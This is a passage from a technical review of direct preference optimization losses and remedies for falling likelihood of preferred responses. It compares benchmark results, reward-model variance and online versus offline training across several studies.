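*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* repeated the test with Gemma-2B-IT and found much less damage. After one pass through the data, DPO had lowered the refusal rate from 80.5 to 77.0 per cent on training prompts and from 72.3 to 70.8 per cent on test prompts. These percentages fit a data set of 370 training and 65 test prompts, so the drop on the test set is one prompt. If the original experiment used the same split, its filtered data set had only about 19 pairs. How far refusals fall probably depends on how long and how hard the model is trained. Both experiments used small models and an automatic judge of refusals.

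### Better answers despite the fall

In ordinary chat training, answers often improve while preferred responses become less likely. *DPO-Shift* reports this for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded answers out of ten, Llama's score rose from 5.64 to 6.51 and Qwen's from 5.88 to 6.88.

Preventing most of the fall did not improve these scores. The perplexity of preferred test responses, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability, was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after a mild version of DPO-Shift. The difference is about 1.4 nats per token, or nearly 300 nats for a 200-token response. On MT-Bench, the mild version scored 6.44 with Llama, slightly below DPO, and tied with DPO when both used Qwen.

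Most chat questions have many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily go to another. Razin and colleagues also think that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following.

A fall that is harmless at first can accompany harm later. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on summaries, 99.6 per cent of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. DPO's win rate declined steeply over the same passes, as described earlier. This does not establish that displacement caused the decline, because excessive training can damage a model in several ways.

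### Mathematics

Displacement is less likely to be benign when a problem has few correct answers, because the probability a correct solution loses is more likely to go to a wrong one. *Cal-DPO* gives some evidence for this from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows percentage scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), science questions (ARC) and instruction following (IFEval).

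| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1 | 2.0 | 58.3 | 3.2 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 1.4 | 61.3 | 10.5 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 1.3 | 60.8 | 11.5 |
| Hinge loss (SLiC) | 33.7 | 1.4 | 55.4 | 12.5 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 2.2 | 57.0 | 13.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9 | 2.4 | 63.2 | 21.7 |

DPO made the model worse at mathematics but improved it on the other two tests. The paper attributes the decline to the falling probability of preferred responses, which its own loss prevents. As written in the paper, however, the hinge loss depends only on the margin and does nothing to keep that probability from falling, yet it did almost as well as the paper's loss on GSM8K. The training data were also general chat, so these scores do not directly measure what happened to correct solutions seen in training. The GRPO experiments described earlier give more direct evidence.

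### Anchoring the preferred response

To help keep the preferred response likely, the most common remedies strengthen the upward push on it relative to the downward push on the rejected response. In DPO, the ratio of the upward push to the downward push is always 1.

The simplest is a supervised term:

DPO loss − λ · log π(y⁺|x).

The ratio is then 1 + λ / (β · σ(−m)), where m is the DPO margin. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, it rises from 2 at the start to 11.5 when the margin reaches 3, because the weight on DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows while the weight on the supervised term stays fixed. Late in training, the supervised term can therefore raise the probabilities of both responses, as CPO often did in the experiments on the disentanglement band. It also trains the model to imitate the preferred response, which is undesirable if that response is only the less bad of the two.

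DPOP, the method of Pal's group, adds a penalty that acts only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. Write r⁺ and r⁻ for the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses to the reference model. The loss is

−log σ( β · (r⁺ − r⁻ − λ · max(0, −r⁺)) ).

When r⁺ is negative, the loss pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes that of the rejected response down. Otherwise the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. The penalty therefore tends to keep the preferred response near its starting probability without raising it much further.

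Cal-DPO sets a target for each response separately:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + (r⁺ − 1/(2β))² + (r⁻ + 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, the squared terms pull the preferred response towards 148 times its reference probability and the rejected response towards 1/148 of its own reference probability. The change takes one line of code and adds no setting to tune. But like IPO, it uses the same targets for weak and strong preferences.

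*Cal-DPO* also compared the three anchors on Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 judging answers against those of the starting model. On summaries, plain DPO won 71.2 per cent of comparisons, DPO with a supervised term 69.4, DPOP 73.0 and Cal-DPO 75.6. On dialogue, the win rates in the same order were 69.3, 65.3, 68.8 and 73.5 per cent. The supervised term lowered DPO's win rate on both tasks, though Pang's group found in 2024 that it helped DPO on reasoning problems, where imitating a correct solution is more clearly useful.

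### Pushing less on the rejected response

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's log ratio by a factor f below one:

−log σ( β · (r⁺ − f · r⁻) ).

The ratio of pushes becomes 1/f, or 1.05 for f = 0.95 and 2 for f = 0.5. *DPO-Shift* shows with a first-order calculation that this helps the preferred response whenever the gradients of the two log probabilities point in similar directions, as they did for 71 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs with Llama 3 8B. The same calculation shows that the margin grows less on most pairs. In the experiments, lower values of f made preferred responses more probable, but the implicit reward ranked fewer pairs correctly. Setting f to 1.05 soon made Llama produce unreadable text.

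Of the 16 constant or changing schedules tested for f, seven beat DPO on MT-Bench with Llama and three with Qwen, so the best schedule's lead over DPO comes partly from picking the best of 16. In a separate comparison, DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO when f was close to one, but the judge also considered how close each answer was to the reference answer in the data set, which favours a method that keeps such answers likely.

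Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push only on rejected responses that are already improbable. Their loss replaces the constant f with a gate

g = σ( α · (s − τ) ),

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. With their values α = 50 and τ = 0.1, the gate is 0.92 when s is 0.15, 0.5 when s is 0.1, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. For very unlikely responses it is below 0.01, and what remains is almost entirely an upward push on the preferred response. The method then works much like an anchor.

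They measured the effects on Pythia 410M, a very small model, after training on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The table gives changes in nats relative to the model before preference training. The last column covers responses unrelated to the pair.

| Loss | Difference between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
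| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Every loss that protected the preferred response's probability also separated the preferred and dispreferred responses less. The smaller separation alone cannot explain the protection, because DPO after extended supervised training separated the pairs by only 8.9 nats and still lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses by 12.2 nats. This result also counts against Ren and Sutherland's remedy of supervised training on both responses.

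The evidence that gating improves answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged answers to 30 prompts, and the gated methods had win rates of 52 to 69 per cent in all 32 comparisons with their ungated versions. Half of the comparisons used LLaMA 7B. On the same data set, UltraFeedback, DPO had raised the average log-probability of that model's preferred responses by 1.1 nats, so if gating helped there, it must have done so for some reason other than correcting an average fall.

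### A different divergence

SquaredPO, which Pipano and colleagues derived from their lemmas, replaces the Kullback-Leibler penalty with one based on (log t)²/2, where t is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This function is lowest when a response keeps its reference probability. The loss becomes

−log σ( β · (log t⁺)/t⁺ − β · (log t⁻)/t⁻ ).

The score (log t)/t rises until t reaches e and then falls, so raising a preferred response's probability stops reducing the loss once the response is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The score falls steeply as a response becomes less likely. With β = 0.01 and the preferred response's probability unchanged, the margin reaches 5 when the rejected response's log-probability falls by 4.7 nats. DPO needs a gap of 500 nats for the same margin.

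In the summary experiment, preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Only 4.2 per cent of the responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later one. GPT-4 preferred SquaredPO's summaries to the starting model's 50.8 per cent of the time after one pass, 50.6 after two and 51.0 after four.

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the starting model. After one pass, it matched DPO or was slightly behind on general benchmarks. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.2 per cent, against 29.6 for DPO. The researchers used β = 0.01 for both losses without tuning it for SquaredPO. At that value, SquaredPO's margin grows much faster than DPO's, so its gradient fades much sooner. DPO with a larger β might also have taken longer to decline. SquaredPO needs no extra setting or model, but the main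 evidence for it comes from one model and one data set.

### Changing the optimizer

Another approach leaves the loss alone and changes the training step. Sharpness-aware minimization first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This discourages solutions where the loss curves sharply. The version in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, called logits-SAM, moves only the output-layer weights W, to

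W + ρ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖,

where ∇L is the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to W. It adds 2 to 3 per cent to training time, whereas moving all the weights nearly doubles it.

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, logits-SAM raised the win rate of Pythia 2.8B against the starting model from 70.5 to 72.3 per cent on dialogue and from 84.2 to 89.6 per cent on summaries. It also gave preferred responses a higher probability than the ordinary optimizer did. The distance ρ must be chosen carefully, because only one of the four values tested on Pythia, 0.0001, improved win rates against both the starting model and the preferred responses on both tasks. In the repeated refusal test, 49 of 65 test prompts produced refusals after DPO with logits-SAM, compared with 46 after plain DPO and 47 before training. Adding a CHES filter that removed half the pairs raised the count to 57, compared with 51 for the filter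 alone.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ComPO, a method that avoids using a gradient on difficult pairs. ComPO sets aside pairs whose two responses have log probabilities within 3 nats of each other under the reference model, and trains on the rest with DPO. It then makes 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the output-layer weights and checks whether each one makes the preferred responses in the set-aside pairs more likely and the rejected ones less likely. It uses the results to choose the direction of one update, which changes only about 1 per cent of those weights. If fewer than a fifth of the random changes succeed, ComPO skips the update.

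On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, ComPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 32.6 per cent with DPO to 35.8 per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 24.1 to 26.2 per cent for Mistral 7B Instruct. On Arena-Hard, another set of prompts, the Mistral model's win rate fell from 14.4 to 10.5 per cent. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 5.86 to 7.69, while Llama's rose from 7.93 to 8.05. Such a large gain from a small adjustment suggests that something else differed between the two Mistral evaluations.

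The direct evidence on displacement comes from one pair for each of two models. In one run with Llama, the preferred response's log probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected one's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changes are in the right direction but tiny. The runs used 30 GPUs, and at the reported speed 100 updates would take nearly four hours.

### Choosing more distinct pairs

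The refusal experiment is strong evidence for changing the data, since filtering improved behaviour more than the supervised term did. Computing CHES scores requires only one pass of the model over the data, without any training. The main drawback is that the successful runs discarded at least 85 per cent of the pairs. In the repeated test, removing only half the pairs helped, but there was also much less damage to prevent.

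The choice of similarity measure matters. ComPO's first stage, which removes pairs with similar log probabilities, did little for DPO on its own. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate went from 24.1 to 23.9 per cent for Mistral 7B Instruct and from 32.6 to 32.9 per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Two very different responses can have the same log probability, so this filter removes many pairs that CHES would keep. SA-DPO keeps similar pairs and gives them smaller target margins, but it still pushes the two responses in each pair apart.

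Developers can also avoid creating the harmful pairs. In the refusal experiment, most of them existed only because PairRM had to choose between two responses with the same label. A pair of good refusals contains no useful information for teaching a model to refuse. Dropping ties would have removed those pairs without the need for a similarity score.

### Does sampling from the current model help?

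The models in the refusal experiment wrote their own training pairs, so data that is on-policy in this sense does not prevent catastrophic displacement. The gold responses came from other models, and training on them caused no fall. The researchers sampled the self-written pairs only once, before training, so when the models began to comply with unsafe requests, no pair penalized the new responses.

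Repeated sampling can correct such a shift if the harmful responses appear in the samples. If a model complies 5 per cent of the time, eight samples have about a one in three chance of including a harmful response. When one is included, the next update can make it less likely. A shift towards rare responses could go unnoticed for longer.

GRPO also avoids some harmful comparisons because it doesn't require labeling one of two equally good refusals as the loser. If only refusing is rewarded and all eight answers in a group refuse, each answer's reward equals the group's average, so the rewards cause no update.

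The probability of correct answers can still fall in a similar way, because a group often also contains wrong answers that closely resemble them. Deng, Ren and colleagues observed this in mathematics experiments. Their remedy weakens the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that contribute most to the fall. Measurements after a single update cannot show whether these falls accumulate.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* describes how drops in the probability of correct answers can add up in models that use search tools. As these answers lose probability, the model's responses become less confident, which makes the gradients larger and can make training collapse. The paper proposes a penalty that applies only when likelihood falls, much as DPOP's does. Sampling from the current model therefore makes it easier to correct a harmful shift, but it does not stop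 similar answers from lowering each other's probability.

Fresh samples can also help without new labels. An online version of ComPO uses the samples to estimate how far the model has moved from the reference model and takes smaller steps when the model has moved too far. Chen and colleagues report that this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.2 to 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 4B and from 40.0 to 42.1 per cent for Gemma 3 4B.

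### Recipes for open models

Meta and Nvidia added a supervised loss on preferred responses to the DPO loss when training Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 340B, two large open models released in 2024. For OLMo 2, released around the start of 2025, the Allen Institute for AI used length-normalized DPO on data that included the model's own responses, and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

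Two later recipes, both from 2025, rely on pairs with a clear difference in quality. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face took preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. It then trained the model with Anchored Preference Optimization, which compares each response separately with the reference model and can therefore raise the preferred response's probability directly. The Allen Institute for AI used the same two Qwen models to build pairs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, which it trained first with DPO on those pairs and then with reinforcement learning.

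These pairs are distinct but not on-policy. By Ren and Sutherland's account, they should carry a high risk of squeezing, because a capable model would seldom write what a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes. Two successful recipes used such pairs, which suggests that a clear difference in quality can matter more than keeping every rejected response likely. However, developers choose data for overall performance, not just to prevent displacement.

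## Which properties of a loss predict a better model?

Ranking accuracy does not reliably predict the quality of a model's answers, partly because it counts all mistakes equally and covers only the pairs in the test set.

Suppose five responses to a prompt have true qualities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0. The reference model writes each one a fifth of the time, so its average quality is 0.68. We then train it on one of four scores to the RLHF optimum with β = 1, where each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

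| Scores, from the truly best response to the worst | Pairs in the right order | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 0 | 4 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 | 6 of 10 | 0.35 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.94 |
| 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.68 |

The score that gets six pairs right halves the model's quality because it puts the worst response on top, while the score that gets only four right reverses the order of the good responses, which does little harm. If the test pairs leave out the worst response, the harmful score's accuracy is 100 per cent and the useful score's is zero.

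The last score ranks everything correctly but hardly changes the model. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) makes the same point about policies, which can rank two responses correctly and still give them almost equal probability. In this example, a smaller β would solve the problem because it widens every gap equally. It would help less if the gaps were small only among responses the model is likely to write.

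### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this problem in the second stage of RLHF. They measure the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over responses sampled from the model under training. If each response has its own logit, gradient ascent first raises the expected reward at the rate

Σ π(y|x)² · (r(x, y) − r̄)²,

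where r̄ is the average reward. This rate can never exceed the variance. For language models in general, they prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer, other things being equal. With independent logits, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives a single good response a much higher reward than the rest.

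To test this, they trained Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts, with a strong public reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models with the same loss but varied the share of training pairs written by the Pythia model itself. A sixth kept the true reward's ranking but shrank the gaps between rewards. The table shows some of these reward models on a common scale.

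| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own pairs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on its own pairs | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback pairs | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations rest on only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so they do not show that accuracy is generally harmful.

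Variance also predicts training speed better than it predicts the final result. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as training continued. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance increased that model's own reward the most, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the model's accuracy was low.

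### Validation loss as a guide

Low loss on held-out pairs only weakly predicted benchmark scores in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026), even though loss, unlike accuracy, takes the size of errors into account. The researchers trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each with at least nine combinations of learning rate and β, and measured the results on eleven benchmarks. The run with the lowest held-out loss produced a model roughly halfway between the best and the worst. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and benchmark scores was 0.10 to 0.18.

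Two models can have the same DPO loss but diverge from the reference model by different amounts, because the loss multiplies the log ratios by β. A model with a third of another's β and three times its log ratios has exactly the same loss. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports two runs with a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.03 and a third of the learning rate. Their validation losses differed by less than 0.01, but one model's divergence from the reference model was about 6.5 times the other's.

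β is not the whole explanation, however. When Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same β, the correlation with overall quality still varied from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

### Curvature and the tail of the loss

A squared loss curves equally at every margin, whereas the logistic loss flattens out as the margin grows. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this affects how much a low loss reveals about the policy. Let ε be the excess loss, c the curvature of the loss, C a constant that is larger when the data cover good responses poorly, and R a bound on the differences of log ratios. The divergence of the trained policy from the optimal one is then at most

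√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (eᴿ/2) · (Cε/c).

A flatter loss has a smaller c, so the same excess loss allows a larger divergence. This favours the squared loss, but "optimal" here means the minimizer of the loss in question, so the bound does not compare the losses against a common standard. The logistic loss is also not flat where judges disagree. For a 70:30 preference, its curvature at the optimum is 0.21, and it falls to nearly zero only when margins grow very large, as they can with one label per pair.

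This happened in their experiment. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared its summaries with those of the starting model. At first, both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate. The logistic runs peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss runs stayed near their peak. By the end, the difference of log ratios averaged 73 nats with the logistic loss and under 5 with the squared loss. At those points the logistic loss was about 3,000 times flatter as a function of the scaled margin.

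With R = 73, the factor eᴿ makes the bound meaningless, so the theory predicts which loss is at risk of failing but not how well either model will write. The tuning was also limited to three values of β for each loss, from 0.1 to 1, and the logistic loss did best at the lowest.

More careful tuning removed the difference between DPO and IPO on the same task. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned both losses and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each for one pass through the data. With GPT-4o as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 91.2 per cent of the time and IPO's 91.4 per cent. The best β for DPO was 0.05, below the range Agarwal and colleagues had tried.

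Tang and colleagues also found that the losses in generalized preference optimization (GPO), a convex family that includes DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, reach similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model, but at different settings. The tail of a loss therefore seems to matter most when training runs too long or β is badly chosen. Mohri and Zhong's margin-capacity ordering also favours some tails over others, but they tested it by measuring ranking accuracy, not by evaluating written answers.

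*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, where the algorithm observes a reward for each response. It proves that three algorithms with squared losses preserve the model's coverage of possible answers. This supports the case for squared losses, though rewards contain more information than preference pairs.

### The reference term and length normalization

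Agarwal and colleagues also trained with a version of each loss that omits the reference model. With the squared loss, the version that kept the reference model was slightly but consistently better. With the logistic loss, the two versions did about equally well against the starting model, and both collapsed.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the reference term either. One loss they tested, ORPO, scores a response by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. ORPO and SimPO, which use no reference model, did about as well as DPO and IPO when the starting model had plenty of supervised training, but worse when it had seen only 1 to 5 per cent of the supervised data. A reference term may therefore help most when a model has had little supervised training.

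Length normalization is harder to judge because SimPO adds it while also removing the reference model and introducing a target margin. ORPO and ASFT also normalize for length, and ASFT uses the same score as ORPO but no pairs. On one benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter model, ORPO and SimPO ranked highest and ASFT ranked last, so normalization alone does not determine the result.

SimPO's results also vary greatly between studies. Li (2026, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SimPO was 11.5 percentage points less accurate than DPO over five runs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO was the most accurate method, with 85.8 per cent against DPO's 83.9.

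Li's settings for SimPO, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, may explain much of its poor result at the smaller size. With these settings, a preferred response that leads by 0.3 nats per token has a margin of only 0.03, and the pair's gradient weight is 0.615, compared with 0.622 for a tie. The loss is almost a straight line, so it keeps trying to widen the margin on pairs the model already ranks well. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics with larger Qwen 2.5 models, the best β was 20, the highest value they tried. Li's result at 7 billion parameters shows that a low β does not always hurt, but that result lacks repeated runs with real random variation. It also reflects formatting, since SimPO's answers followed the required format unusually well.

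### Pairs or single responses

Some losses do not compare responses at all. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. Let z be the log ratio of a response's trained to reference probability, and K the average log ratio in the batch, which serves as a reference point. According to *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026), which uses KTO, the losses are

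desirable response: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(z − K)))

undesirable response: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(K − z))).

KTO's weights λ_D and λ_U can balance desirable and undesirable labels. Like the Savage loss, KTO's loss levels off for responses that the model gets badly wrong, so mislabelled examples harm training less.

KTO also discards information about how responses rank. Suppose λ_D = λ_U, K is fixed, and people call a response desirable with probability p. The expected loss is then p − (2p − 1) · σ(β(z − K)) plus a constant, up to the weight. If p is above one half, the loss keeps falling as z grows, so minimising it pushes z up without limit whether 60 or 90 per cent of people like the response. The logistic loss also uses single responses but preserves the order, because its optimal score is log(p / (1 − p)), which increases with p.

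Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of the two approaches, but it did not include KTO. They tuned eight losses, usually over four learning rates and at least six values of β. The table shows Llama models' win rates on summaries and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, and Qwen 2.5 models' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Loss | Summaries, 3B | ArenaHard, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
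|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO (pairs) | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO (pairs) | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairs) | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (pairs) | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero (single) | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA (single) | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO (single) | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
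| ASFT (single) | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Pairwise and single-response losses had overlapping scores on summaries. On ArenaHard and the 14-billion-parameter mathematics test, every pairwise loss beat every single-response loss, by an average of 4.8 and 1.5 points respectively. Preference training added far more than either gap. Every pairwise loss also beat every single-response loss in the chat tests on Mistral 7B. Cal-DPO is a borderline case because its loss contains both a pairwise term and a target for each response.

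The clearest evidence comes from losses that share a score and differ only in whether they compare responses. At 14 billion parameters, ORPO, which compares responses, beat ASFT, which does not, by 7.4 points on ArenaHard and 2.0 on mathematics. With two other scores, pairwise training led by 2.4 and 0.9 points on the same mathematics test. Some of the gap could come from tuning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, three of the four single-response losses did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so an even lower one might have improved their results.

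Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that single-response losses waste model capacity. Adding the same amount to the scores of both responses changes a single-response loss but not a pairwise one, so a model trained with a single-response loss also has to learn how high the scores for each prompt should be. In a toy experiment with tiny networks, pairwise losses did better at intermediate network sizes, and the gap closed once the networks were large enough to learn both the ranking and the score level. However, because a pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, DPO can lower the probability of both responses.

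### The loss against the data and online sampling

Changing where the responses come from can matter more than changing the loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared offline and online training, using the IPO loss for both and varying only the source of the response pairs. The offline runs used a fixed data set, while the online runs sampled new pairs from the current model. A preference model trained on the same fixed data set labelled the new pairs, so the online runs needed no extra human judgments. The study used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges, and the trained models had 770 million parameters.

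Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four data sets (summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness), and it generally did better at the same divergence from the reference model. Offline training was tried with several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, and online training with only one setting, so tuning does not explain the advantage.

They then tested possible explanations for the gap. When they trained offline on all the pairs from an online run, shuffled, most of the gap remained on three of the four data sets. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy. Pairs written by the strong final models did not help much either. Offline training did improve when the pairs came from a model close to the starting one. How closely the pairs resemble what the model currently writes seems to matter more than how varied or good they are.

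Classification accuracy did not explain the gap between online and offline models. Offline models ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the fixed pairs correctly and online models about 50 per cent or less, yet the online models wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate were only weakly correlated, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the two can move in opposite directions late in DPO training.

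Li's results also favour online training, but only on one task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an online method related to GRPO solved 58.0 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 49.1 per cent for DPO and 54.4 per cent for supervised training. On harder competition problems, the five methods were within 0.54 points of each other, and the online method came fourth. This comparison changes both the loss and the data, so it is weaker evidence about sampling than the IPO experiment.

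### How much does the choice of loss matter?

Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about one percentage point, compared with about nine for online training. None of the other 19 losses tested was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. But DPO's accuracy varied by about 2.3 points between runs, and with five runs per loss, an improvement had to be about 6 points to be significant, so ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not. All the losses also used the same β, which may not suit them equally. The experiment gives little reason to expect a large gain from a new loss, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

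The case that the loss matters little is stronger when each method is tuned separately, as in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues. The four pairwise losses scored within 2.5 points of each other on every test in the table, although SimPO beat another pairwise loss by 6.4 points on ArenaHard with Mistral 7B. Settings made a much larger difference. Adding a tunable β to ASFT raised its win rate on summaries by 43.4 points. In the Qwen3 experiments, the best DPO run with 4 billion parameters would beat the worst about 84 per cent of the time, and the worst runs performed worse than the model did before preference training. Settings that worked well for one model size or data set did not reliably work for another.

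But these comparisons can hide the differences that theory predicts. Tuning selects the runs in which a loss did not fail, so a loss that works only in a narrow range of settings can look as good as one that works in a wide range. The logistic and squared losses were nearly equal on summaries after tuning and a single pass through the data, but very different when Agarwal and colleagues kept training. A developer who can do only one or two runs has more reason to care about the difference under longer training.

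Average win rates can also obscure a serious failure on a small share of prompts. In the refusal experiment, DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on unsafe requests by 41 points. If such requests made up 1 per cent of a benchmark, that drop would change the average by at most 0.4 points, well within ArenaHard's margin of error of about 2 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the results from each method's three best settings. Among models with 8 billion parameters, every pairwise loss still beat every single-response loss on AlpacaEval 2, so the difference did not depend on one lucky run. However, these averages give little information about what happens when a developer chooses settings badly. Comparing how often each loss fails would require reporting results from bad settings too.
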